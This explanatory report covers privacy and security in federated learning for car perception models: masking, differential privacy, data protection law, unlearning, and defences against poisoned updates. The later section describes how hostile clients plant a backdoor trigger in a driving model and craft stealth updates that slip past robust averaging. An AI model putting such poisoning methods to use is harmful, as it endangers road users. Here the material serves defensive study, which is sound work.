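Secure aggregation hides individual updates by adding masks that cancel out when the server sums them. Suppose two cars have updates of 5 and 3, and secretly agree on the number 7. One sends 5 + 7 = 12 and the other sends 3 − 7 = −4. The server adds them and gets 8, the correct sum, without learning either update. Real systems use a fresh random mask for every weight and let the numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks random. With more cars, each agrees on masks with several others.

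If the second car loses its connection after agreeing on the mask, the server is left with 12 and can't remove the 7. Practical protocols therefore split each car's secret among other cars in advance, so that enough of them together can supply the missing mask. This adds messages to every round and requires cars to take part in the same round. Secure aggregation also stops the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of poisoning.

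The sum can still reveal something, especially in a small group. With two clients, each can subtract its own update from the sum to obtain the other's. A server that colludes with all but one of the cars can obtain the remaining car's update in the same way. A malicious server can also defeat the masks without help from other cars. Guo and colleagues describe an attack called LOKI, in which the server sends each client a differently altered model so that it can separate their contributions in the sum. Cars can guard against this by checking that they have all received the same model.

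Alternatively, homomorphic encryption lets the server add up numbers it can't read. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) combined it with added noise to train a network that recognises distracted drivers, using six simulated clients. The system encrypts only weight changes above a threshold of about 1.45, equal to the typical size of the noise. Clipping limits the length of each contribution, across all 2.2 million weights, to 1.2, so few changes come near the threshold before noise is added. The noise therefore largely determines which changes the system encrypts.

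The combined system took 8 to 10 per cent longer to run than noise alone. When an attacker intercepted the updates, the combined system kept 78.2 per cent accuracy, while the noise-only version fell to 10.4 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten categories. However, an ordinary encrypted and authenticated connection should also stop this attacker. The stronger reason to use homomorphic encryption is to hide the updates from the server.

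### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, while differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one contributor. It therefore also protects against people who hold the finished model. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) gives the definition. For two datasets x and y that differ in one contribution, and any set of possible results S, a training method M must satisfy

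P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the results would be almost equally likely with or without that contribution, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit set by ε. If δ is negligible and an attacker starts out 50 per cent sure that a car took part, the attacker can become at most 73 per cent sure when ε is 1 and 98 per cent when ε is 4. When ε is 10, the maximum is above 99.99 per cent, which is why *Federated Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) argues that such values offer little reassurance.

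To protect all of a car's data together, the system first clips each update, shrinking it if its length exceeds a set limit. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If the limit is 1 and an update has length 5, the car divides every change by 5. The system then adds random noise to the sum of the updates. With a noise multiplier of 1, the typical size of the noise on each weight equals the clipping limit, which is 1 here.

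The detector from the earlier examples has about 68.2 million weights, so the noise has a length of √68,200,000, or about 8,260. The server divides this noise by the number of cars when it averages the updates. With 100 cars, the noise in the average has length 83, while the average update can't be longer than 1. With 100,000 cars, the noise shrinks to 0.08. Training only 1 per cent of the weights, as LoRA can, would reduce the noise to a tenth of its length for the same number of cars.

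Most experiments have far fewer clients than this. Cherukuri and colleagues simulated up to 800 clients, for which the noise would have length 10. A round with 100,000 cars would require collecting 27 TB of updates. Two data centres could not hide one centre's entire contribution, but they could protect individual pictures.

It also matters who adds the noise. If the server does, the cars have to trust it with their original updates. If each car adds enough noise to protect its update by itself, the noise in the average for 100,000 cars has length 26 instead of 0.08. Chellapandi and colleagues describe vehicles that add noise before uploading and a server that then aggregates securely. Each car then needs to add only a small share of the noise, because the server can recover only the sum.

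The privacy guarantee weakens with each round of training. Gül and colleagues set ε, the limit on privacy loss, to 4 for each round, but over 120 rounds the total came to about 49. A limit that high guarantees almost no privacy, although a real attack may reveal far less than the limit allows. The guarantee also covers each picture separately, and each client held many pictures of the same three to five drivers.

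A differential privacy guarantee that covers all of a car's data is weaker for pedestrians, because several cars can record the same person. If K cars do, the privacy loss bound ε for that person is K times the bound for one car. For example, if 20 cars in the fleet have recorded the same resident walking to work, an ε of 1 for each car becomes 20 for that resident.

The noise added for differential privacy can make models of how people travel much less useful. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) studied networks that produce artificial routes for release in place of real ones. Differential privacy made the routes from all but one type of network less useful, and in one case a measure of how much they differed from real routes rose 2.6-fold.

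Some networks also need changes before training. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (2026) trained two networks to label every pixel in street scenes and had to switch off batch normalisation, because it mixes information between pictures. Batch normalisation seemed to hinder gradient inversion in the detector tests, so a developer who switches it off should make sure to add enough noise. The paper also uses random cropping, which is common in training. A face or number plate in one part of a picture is often outside the crop, which strengthens the privacy protection for that detail without extra noise.

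### Blurring and trusted hardware

Blurring removes a face or number plate before the car stores the picture, so it protects against later leaks from the recording, the update and the finished model. The car detects faces and plates, then blurs them too strongly for the blur to be reversed. It can do this after making driving decisions but before saving the clip, so that braking is not delayed.

Blurring hides only the faces that the detector finds. If it finds 99 per cent of them and its misses are independent, a pedestrian who appears in 30 pictures has a 26 per cent chance of being left unblurred in at least one. Clothing, location and time can also identify someone whose face is hidden. Blurring also removes the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, which could help to predict whether they will step into the road, and a model trained on blurred pictures might learn to associate blurred patches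 with people.

Trusted hardware protects data while a server is using it. Part of the processor keeps its memory encrypted, so even the server's operator can't read it. Before uploading, the car checks a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the program running inside, and it sends data only if that program is on its approved list. The program could average updates or run the second half of a driving model on a car's features.

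Trusted hardware is useful for offloading, where secure aggregation can't help because the server has to answer each car individually. The carmaker needs suitable processors and has to accept some slowdown. The car's owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the program it runs. Attackers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring timing or power use, and the hardware can't prevent a leak if the program's results reveal too much.

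The table matches each defence to the people it protects against.

| Who could look | What they could learn | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Updates, features and positions in transit | Ordinary encrypted connection | Little extra computing |
| Honest-but-curious server operator | Traits of one car's data, and pictures in unfavourable training setups | Secure aggregation | Extra messages, shared rounds and no inspection of single updates |
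| Malicious server operator | Exact training pictures | Checks that every car has the same approved model | Independent approval and checking software in the car |
| Another client, or anyone with the finished model | Whether a picture or car contributed | Differential privacy | Lower accuracy, or a very large number of cars per round |
| Server that receives features | A recognisable version of the current picture | Trusted hardware, or features from deeper layers | Special processors, or more computing in the car |
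| Nearby vehicle or roadside unit | The sender's position, and the type and colour of vehicles | Sending detections instead of features, which still reveals position | Loss of the extra accuracy from shared features |
| Anyone who obtains stored recordings | Faces and number plates | Blurring before storage | Missed faces and lost visual detail |

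## Meeting data protection and data export law

Encryption, added noise and blurring limit what an outsider can learn from a car's data. The law also governs why a company records people, who it gives the data to, and what it must do when someone wants a recording deleted. Federated learning helps with only some of these duties, and with only some of the harms behind four recent disputes.

### Four disputes over car data

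In April 2023, the Reuters article *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Jin and Cunningham, 2023) reported that Tesla employees had passed around private recordings. According to Fortune (2023), nine former employees described the practice, which ran from 2019 to 2022. One video apparently showed a naked man approaching a car. The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reports that Reuters never obtained the images, and that some former employees had seen colleagues share recordings only for work.

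Tesla staff had access to the recordings because people had to label them. Federated training would have kept most clips in the cars, but a developer would still want to upload the difficult ones for labeling, so some private images would still have reached the office. Strict limits on which employees could open or copy a clip would have addressed the problem more directly.

A security flaw that became public at the end of 2024 exposed several terabytes of location data from about 800,000 electric cars, stored by Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, outsiders could obtain a copy of an application's memory, which contained the keys to the storage. For 460,000 cars, the data was precise enough to reveal a driver's habits, such as regular stops at an addiction clinic. Cariad said it had collected the data to improve batteries and software,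 and knew of no access by anyone except the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association that reported the flaw.

Federated learning could have prevented much of this harm. The cars could have trained a battery model on their own charging records and sent only updates, leaving no log of journeys to expose. Less precise positions would also have helped. Those from VW and Seat cars were accurate to ten centimetres, but an engineer studying how batteries age in cold weather could probably manage with the nearest ten kilometres. However, the data came through an app that shows owners their car's condition, and such an app usually needs some data on a server.

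General Motors, by contrast, passed its data on deliberately. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process, then sold precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles without consent. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) explains that data brokers could sell the information on to insurers, which could charge drivers more for frequent speeding or hard braking. Federated learning offers no protection against a company that wants to sell the data. Even if the car had calculated a risk score and sent only that, GM could have sold the score.

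In the most recent dispute, in July 2026, Waymo disabled a robotaxi in San Mateo, California, and called the police on its two 15-year-old passengers. Police alleged that the two had been drinking and firing toy guns from the car, and said possible charges depended on video from inside it. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, also describes a 2025 hit-and-run in Los Angeles in which police used a Waymo car's video of the street.

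Neither use involved training, so federated learning would have changed nothing. Even if the video had stayed in the car, police could have obtained it through a court order requiring the company to retrieve it, unless it had been deleted quickly. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Neuman interviewed, considers some monitoring reasonable and compares it to a taxi driver looking in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT worries that companies could use safety duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data for unspecified later purposes.

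### The rules in Europe, China and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground to use such information, and the two most relevant to training are consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest applies when the company has a good reason to use the data and the person's own interests do not outweigh it. The ePrivacy Directive separately requires consent to store information on a user's device or read it from there, with narrow exceptions.

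The European Data Protection Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) treat cars like phones under the device rule. The car industry complained that the draft was too broad and even covered communication within the vehicle, according to Just Auto's *Connected vehicles not the same as smartphones says EU auto industry*.

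Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given people who own or lease a car a right to the data it generates. They can have the maker pass the data on, for example to an independent garage. Makers of cars that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where this is relevant and technically feasible.

The EU is negotiating a larger change, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the Data Act. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Their text would let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many developers already rely on this ground, but its use is disputed. The member states would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating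 stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The privacy campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

Under China's automotive data provisions, in force since October 2021, companies should process data in the vehicle unless sending it out is necessary, and should collect nothing by default. They must store "important data" in China and may export it only after a government security assessment. This category includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. In June 2025 the industry ministry and other agencies published draft guidance on which automotive data count as important in activities such as research and automated driving. Since January 2026, companies have also been able to use official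 certification for some exports of personal information, but important data still needs the assessment.

Mapping law also restricts data collection. Under a 2022 notice from China's natural resources ministry, using a connected car to record coordinates, images or lidar points of its surroundings may count as surveying, which requires a licence. Foreign carmakers therefore work with licensed Chinese companies.

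The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it finalised an order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not disclose location or driving behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile files on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must obtain consent before collecting data from connected cars, with some exceptions, and let customers request copies or deletion of their data. About twenty states have general privacy laws. In 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because the company demanded too much information from people who wanted to opt out of data sales.

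### Permission to train

Keeping recordings in the car does not remove the need for a legal basis. The ePrivacy rule applies to any information on a device, personal or not. In federated learning, the server stores a model in the car and then receives an update computed from the car's recordings. On a literal reading, both steps need the user's consent unless they are strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. A carmaker could argue that better driving is part of the service, but the car can drive without taking part in training.

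The carmaker also remains legally responsible for the training done in the car, because it decides why and how that training takes place. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* makes a similar point about drug development, where hospitals and companies must ensure that local training itself complies with the GDPR and may share responsibility. Several carmakers training one model together would have to agree on who informs drivers and who answers their requests.

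Consent for training must be separate from the contract to buy or lease the car. The EDPB's June 2026 summary, *Connected vehicles & mobility data*, adds that someone who refuses must still be able to buy and drive the vehicle. Consent also covers only the purposes the person agreed to, so if an owner lets the maker read data for maintenance, the maker needs new consent before training a driving model on it. Consent is harder to obtain when a car is borrowed or rented, because the driver may never have seen the owner's settings.

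Legitimate interest is the more practical legal ground for recordings of strangers. According to Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the EDPB confirmed in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, that legitimate interest can support AI training. The company has to name a legitimate purpose, show that it needs the personal data for that purpose, and weigh the effect on the people concerned.

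Federated learning should help a developer when its interests are weighed against those of the people recorded, since fewer people see the recordings. It could also make pooled training harder to justify. If a federated model performs almost as well, a regulator can ask why the developer needs to gather the recordings in one place. The developer could reply that even a small difference in performance matters when it involves emergency braking, and that engineers can't investigate a mistake without seeing the picture that caused it. Both are reasonable arguments for uploading particular clips, but weaker ones for uploading everything.

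### People outside the car

Pedestrians can't give consent through a car's touchscreen. The EDPB's connected-vehicle guidelines leave the filming of public places to national law. In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*, a letter to a member of the European Parliament, the board's chair explains that differing national requirements make full consistency harder to reach (Talus, 2025). Companies must still assess the risks, inform people and respect their rights.

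In 2019 Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg after noticing unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The car was recording traffic to test and train a system for avoiding accidents. The data protection regulator for Lower Saxony later announced a €1.1 million fine for four minor violations (LfD Niedersachsen, *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen*, 2022). The car lacked magnetic signs telling other road users about the recording. Volkswagen also had no data processing contract with the firm that carried out the drives, had not assessed the privacy risks in advance, and had not fully documented its safeguards.

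The regulator did not object to the test drives themselves, in part because they served road safety. This supports the developers' case, since a company can lawfully record strangers for training if it informs them and plans the work properly. But signs are easier to fit to a few test cars than to every customer's car, and when a car passes at 50 kilometres per hour, a pedestrian has little time to read on its sign how long the company keeps the video.

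In an industry statement reported by Just Auto, carmakers have also argued that they can't identify the pedestrians their cameras record. That may be true of a distant figure or a lidar outline, but it is less convincing for a clear video of a face or a number plate, particularly with a time and place attached. The GDPR covers people whom a company could identify indirectly, even if it doesn't intend to.

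In China, if a car records people outside it for driving safety and the company can't obtain their consent, the company must anonymise the data before sending it out of the vehicle, by deleting the pictures that identify them or masking their faces. Federated learning makes this rule easier to satisfy because the pictures stay in the car. In the United States, people generally have little legal protection against being filmed on a public street, although Illinois requires consent for collecting scans of face geometry.

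Federated learning reduces the number of people who might see a pedestrian's picture, but the pedestrian still has no say in the recording or the training. Blurring the picture before storing it protects the pedestrian more than federated learning does.

### Collecting no more than necessary

Of the duties in data protection law, federated learning best fits the requirement that companies collect only the data they need. The EDPB recommends processing data in the car wherever possible. If a service needs a result outside the car, the board suggests sending only that result. For example, the car could calculate a monthly driving score and send it to an insurer without sending data on each journey.

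Some ordinary training clips are unusually sensitive under these rules because they can reveal traffic offences. Speed combined with a precise location can reveal speeding, and a video can show the driver crossing a solid white line. The EDPB says companies outside the car generally may not process data that reveals such offences. A clip saved because the driver braked hard could easily contain both speed and location, so a developer would have to remove or blur one of them before upload. Training in the car avoids sending the clip, but the EDPB also wants the driver to have full control over local processing.

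Federated learning can also make this duty harder to meet, because a car that trains at night keeps its recordings for longer. The EDPB warns that local data can leak when someone sells parts of the vehicle. Encryption and automatic deletion after training would limit this risk.

### Access and deletion

Owners can't easily check or delete their data if the company no longer knows whose it is. Tesla says it can't provide copies of opted-in camera recordings because it doesn't link them to the owner or the vehicle. The GDPR doesn't oblige a company to identify people just to answer their requests. However, IAPP's *Former Tesla employees allege they circulated videos of customers* reports that several former employees told Reuters a Tesla program could show where a video had been recorded. A recording made outside an owner's house may identify them even without an account number.

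With federated learning, the owner can delete the recordings on the car, and there are no copies in a data centre to trace. The EDPB recommends a simple delete button and wants personal data that is no longer needed to be deleted when the car is sold. Carmakers reply that they must keep some technical data, such as fault codes and software versions, for repairs, inspections and product liability. These positions are compatible if the button deletes video and journey records but leaves the fault codes.

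A pedestrian is worse off than the car's user, because to find one person's picture on a million cars, the maker would have to send out a description of the face and search every car for it. That search would invade privacy more than the original recording. The Data Act doesn't help the pedestrian, because it gives rights to the car's user. If that user asks for video showing other people, the maker needs a legal basis under the GDPR to hand it over.

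### Removing one person from a trained model

Deleting a recording does not undo its effect on a model. Training changes millions of weights a little at a time, and each change builds on the earlier ones.

The three cars from the averaging example show the difficulty. The snow car raised the shared weight from 0.3 to 0.37. The 0.3 is the average of the other two cars' weights, 0.2 and 0.5, with the first counting double because that car has twice as many images. If the snow car's owner withdraws after that round, the other two cars each move the weight halfway from 0.37 towards their own values in the next round, returning 0.285 and 0.435. Their weighted average is 0.335, but it would have been 0.3 if the snow car had never taken part, so half of the snow car's influence remains. In this example the rest fades with further rounds, but this is not guaranteed in a neural network.

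The sure way to remove a car's influence from a model is to return to the last version before the car joined and retrain without it. If the car joined in the fifth of 50 nightly rounds, the fleet would have to repeat 46 nights of training. The other cars may have deleted their recordings by then, which would make it impossible to repeat the same training. A developer with pooled data, by contrast, can remove one file and retrain. Although federated learning makes recordings easier to delete, it makes it harder to remove what a model learned from them. Secure aggregation adds to the difficulty because it hides each car's update from the server, which therefore cannot subtract it.

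Researchers call the removal of such influence machine unlearning. One approach divides the data into, for example, ten groups and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. The car then has to run all ten models or a single "student" model trained to imitate them, which the developer must retrain after each deletion. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. These need less computation, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the data's influence. In a fleet of a million cars, if one owner in a thousand asked for deletion each month, the developer would receive more than 30 requests a day. It would probably collect them and leave out the affected data the next time it trained a model from scratch.

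Whether the law requires this depends on whether the model contains personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify people in the training data or query it to extract their data. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* explains that regulators must assess anonymity case by case. An object detector that returns boxes and labels should meet this standard more easily than a model that generates realistic street scenes. A developer would still need evidence from attacks on its own model, and differential privacy would strengthen the claim that the model is anonymous.

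Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The EDPB's opinion lists this as a possible response to unlawful training. In the United States, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models in 2021 because of how it had obtained the pictures. Keeping recordings in cars would not protect a model from such an order if the company had trained it without permission.

### Sending updates across borders

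The legal argument for cross-border federated learning, such as NVIDIA's system, is that a company may export model weights even where it can't export the recordings. EU law allows the export of recordings, but only with safeguards, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately or a contract with approved clauses. Letting an engineer outside the EU open a European recording remotely also requires such safeguards, even if the file stays on a European server.

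These transfer rules don't apply to anonymous updates, but regulators have warned developers not to assume that an update is anonymous. In their *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, call for a careful technical and legal analysis of each system. They also promote federated learning as a way to train AI with more respect for personal data. Similarly, *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, recommends assessing what an attacker could learn from a single client's update and adding other privacy techniques where there is a risk.

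The safest arrangement is to combine updates before they leave the country. If a server in Germany averages updates from 10,000 cars with equal weight, each car contributes one ten-thousandth of the result. With secure aggregation and enough added noise, the developer has a good argument that the average is anonymous. It is much harder to argue that a single car's update is anonymous when it is sent straight to a server abroad.

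Carmakers have a strong practical argument against treating all weights as personal data. A global carmaker installs the same model in cars in many countries, whether it trained the model with federated learning or on pooled recordings. If the weights always counted as personal data, every software release would be an international transfer of information about the people in the training pictures. Opinion 28/2024 avoids this by allowing a model to count as anonymous if the developer can show that it is.

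In China, anonymity may not be enough, because the restrictions also protect information about places. The weights of a traffic light detector are unlikely to reveal the layout of a military site, but a network that has learned to reconstruct maps of particular streets might reveal more. Before exporting updates trained on important data, a company should settle with the Chinese authorities whether the updates still contain any, rather than rely on its own judgement.

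American rules can restrict both data leaving the country and software entering it. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited deals that give companies linked to China access to precise locations from more than 1,000 US devices, even if the data is encrypted or stripped of names. A model can also fall under the rule if it can reveal sensitive data from its training set, as a chatbot does in one of the rule's examples. A separate Commerce Department rule bars automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. If a Chinese subsidiary trains part of a shared model, its contribution could create a compliance problem for the American version, even if no recordings or personal details have crossed the border.

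## Checking an updated model before it reaches the road

An updated model can drive worse than the old one, even if the company had the right to train on its recordings. One faulty or hostile client can damage the shared model, and training without such clients can still make it worse in some conditions. The developer therefore needs to screen the clients' updates and test the combined model. In Europe, an authority must also approve the driving system before customers use it.

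### Faulty and hostile updates

Most bad updates will probably come from faults. For example, a garage might replace a windscreen and leave the camera behind it one degree out of line. If the car labels its pictures by projecting lidar boxes or its own later path onto them, every label will be slightly wrong, and the car will train on them all. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) lists software bugs and transmission errors as other causes, and notes that an honest client with unusual data can send an update that looks just as defective.

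In a poisoning attack, someone who controls a car deliberately corrupts the update it sends. They can change the car's training data, for instance by labelling red lights as green, or skip the training and write the update directly. Some attackers want to ruin the model, while others plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, by adding a small mark to some training pictures and giving those pictures the wrong label. The model then works normally until the mark appears in a camera image. Every car in the fleet receives the shared model, so the attacker can use one car to make another fail.

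### Why averaging is fragile

Suppose five cars return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20 for one weight. The mean is 4.8, although four of the five values are close to 1. The median, the middle value when the five are sorted, is 1.0.

An attacker can also aim for a specific average. If the other four values add up to 4.0 and the attacker wants an average of 2, it sends 6. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* proves that, in general, a single client can set a weighted average to any value. The client needs to know the total of the other clients' updates, which it can estimate by subtracting its own update from an earlier shared model. Federated averaging makes the attack even easier if the server accepts the number of images a client reports without checking it, because that number determines the client's influence.

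Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that extreme values affect less. The simplest rule takes the median separately for each of the model's weights. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03 in this example. Krum, a distance-based rule, compares whole updates and keeps the one with the closest neighbours. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, define its score for update xᵢ as

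score(xᵢ) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The sum covers the n − q − 2 updates closest to xᵢ, where n is the number of clients and q is the number of bad ones. With five cars and one bad one, the rule compares each value with its two nearest neighbours. A value of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while 20 scores 18.9² + 19², or about 718. Krum keeps 1.0 and discards the other four cars' updates for that round.

These rules only work if bad clients are a minority in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the share of bad clients among the cars taking part at the time matters more than their share of the whole fleet. The rules also need enough clients. With only two, as in NVIDIA's cross-border system, the median equals the mean, and comparing the updates can't show which one is wrong. The rules also don't help with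 a fault that most cars share. If a bug in the labelling software shifts every car's boxes to the left, the median is as wrong as the mean.

### Attacks on driving models

Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, trained a small network to recognise traffic-light colours. Five of the 20 simulated clients were hostile, and the clients' data was uneven. With plain averaging, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent or more under six of the seven attacks. In the seventh, the hostile clients planted a trigger and scaled up their updates to outweigh the others, and accuracy fell from 99.7 to 51.3 per cent. Under that attack, accuracy was 99.4 per cent with the trimmed mean, 99.0 with the median and 98.6 with Krum. Krum did worse against an attack designed for it, which lowered its accuracy from 98.4 to 84.3 per cent.

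The failed models in this study repeatedly scored 51.20, 45.88 or 2.92 per cent. These figures add up to exactly 100, so they are probably the shares of the three colours in the test pictures, and the failed models probably gave the same answer for every light. If so, a model that missed every light of the rarest colour, presumably yellow, could still score 97 per cent. Mia and Amini report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show the accuracy for each colour or how often the hidden trigger worked.

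In *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ben Chaabene (2026) ran a much smaller test with three physical model cars, one of which changed labels before training. When that car took part in most training rounds, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 73.9 per cent. A defence that checked updates in the cars, then between cars and finally on the server recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it needed a clean set of labelled pictures for comparison.

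*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on a model that predicts a car's path from one picture. The tests used real recordings from 14 European countries and 40 simulated clients, four of them hostile. In the reversed-path attack, the hostile clients multiplied the correct paths by −100. In the stealth attack, they trained a model to make large errors while keeping its weights close to those of an honestly trained one. The table shows the model's error on test pictures, so lower is better.

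| How the server combines updates | No attack | Reversed paths | Stealth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.1 | 7.9 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 million |
| Krum | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust based on similarity to the server's own update | 3.0 | 3.6 | 484 |
| Rejecting updates with high error on the server's pictures | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The stealth attack got past the rules that look for unusual weights because its weights were not unusual. Testing each update on images worked better, although another attack, which shuffled the weights, raised the error under that defence to 4.4. Combining two image-based defences kept the error at about 3 throughout.

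Random selection of clients also helps the attacker. The server picked 10 of the 40 clients for each round, and the trimmed mean dropped two from each end. The chance of picking three or more hostile clients is about 4 per cent in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 30 rounds is 72 per cent. Using more clients per round largely removes this problem. If a tenth of the fleet is hostile and 1,000 cars take part in each round, the hostile share will practically never reach a fifth, the share trimmed from each end.

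None of the defences stopped the hidden trigger. The hostile clients pasted a red square, a tenth of the picture's height, into 30 per cent of their pictures and bent the end of the path to the right. With plain averaging, the error was 3.19 on normal pictures and 3.52 on those with the square. The difference is small because only the last 5 of the path's 17 points change, but those points decide whether the car leaves its lane. In one demonstration, a person in a street photograph held up a laptop displaying the square, and the model planned a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction. Getting past the defence in one round was enough to spread the trigger to every client.

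The tests used still pictures, and no car drove the predicted paths. Garg and colleagues also divided the pictures among clients at random, which they call unrealistic. Random division makes honest clients resemble each other more than they would in a real fleet, where hostile updates should therefore be even harder to spot.

### Honest cars that look like outliers

Robust averaging can discard the data a fleet needs most. Suppose 95 cars on dry roads return 0.3 for a model weight and five cars in snow return 1.0. The mean is 0.335, so the cars in snow shift the result slightly. The median is 0.3, the same as it would be without them.

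Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 clients, all honest. They used images of handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and gave the clients different mixtures. Plain averaging scored 98.75 per cent, while the robust rules, Krum and the median, scored 89.90 and 80.36. Models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. In a fleet, the equivalent would be a model that recognises cars and lorries but not wheelchairs.

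An attacker can exploit this without sending anything suspicious. In a second test, five of 25 clients copied an honest client's update, which gave that client's data too much influence. On uneven data, accuracy fell to 64 per cent with the median and 37 per cent with Krum, but stayed at 93 per cent with plain averaging.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server sorts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust aggregation rule to the averages. Averaging makes an update from a car driven in snow stand out less, but it also lets one bad update contaminate its whole group. With 20 clients, two of them bad, groups of two can raise the bad share from 10 per cent of the updates to 20 per cent of the averages.

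Another option, centred clipping, limits each client's influence without excluding anyone. It starts from a guess at the average and pulls any update that is too far away back to a set distance from that guess. In the five-car example, with a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the value of 20 counts as 1.5 and the result is 1.1. A snow car returning 1.4 would count in full. This rule scored 98.78 per cent on the uneven digits and 91.5 per cent under the copying attack.

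Recent work has not resolved this conflict. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that the more the clients' data differs, the harder it is to tell hostile updates from honest ones. *LEAN* (2026), a method for clients with uneven data and poor connections, avoids the problem by assuming that every client is honest. A carmaker can't safely assume that about customers' cars, but it could compare each car's updates only with those from cars that drove in similar weather, if it is willing to collect the weather information.

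### Screening updates the server cannot see

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it can't take a median, calculate distances or test one car's update on pictures. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the technique protects confidentiality but does not stop a client from submitting a malicious update. In the five-car example, the server would receive a total of 24 and could not detect that one car had sent 20.

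Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, offer a partial solution by letting a car prove that its update satisfies a rule without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (2025) combines secure aggregation with proofs that no weight change exceeds a set limit. This stops a car from sending 20 when the limit is 2, but it would not stop the stealth attack or a patient attacker with a trigger. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), earlier secure systems could perform only basic size checks like this one. *ByzSFL* has the clients calculate how much each update should count and prove that they did so correctly. More complex proofs require more computing in the car.

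A simpler compromise, based on bucketing, is for the server to use secure aggregation within groups of ten cars and compare the group averages. If 20 of 1,000 cars were hostile, at most 20 of the 100 groups would contain one, so a median of the group averages could still work. However, rejecting a group discards up to nine honest updates, and a sum of ten hides each car's update less well than a sum of 1,000. Trusted hardware could also screen individual updates without showing them to the operator.

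Attackers will adapt to whatever screening a developer chooses. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attackers who optimise their updates to pass common defences. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) recommends watching for changes in accuracy across the fleet as well as using outlier rules, which can't guarantee protection once too many vehicles are hostile.

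### Testing the combined model

Regression testing checks whether the new model does anything worse than the old one. The easiest way is to replay recorded scenes through both. Suppose that in a set of 10,000 scenes, the new model passes 150 that the old one failed but fails 100 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises by half a percentage point, but engineers still need to look at the 100 new failures, particularly if most of them involve the same kind of road user.

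A model's average score can rise while its performance in one condition falls sharply. If cyclists at night make up 2 per cent of the test scenes, a model that scores 20 points lower on them and 1 point higher on everything else gains 0.58 points overall. Scoring each condition separately reveals the loss, but only if each condition has enough scenes. With 200 conditions and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per condition, about ten will look worse by chance.

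Federated learning makes it harder to test a new model by replaying recorded drives, because the relevant recordings are in the cars. A developer can send the model to parked cars, have them test it on recordings they did not use for training, and collect only the scores. But this requires reliable labels in the car, and an attacker who controls a car can report false scores. The developer therefore still needs a permanent set of test recordings from its own vehicles.

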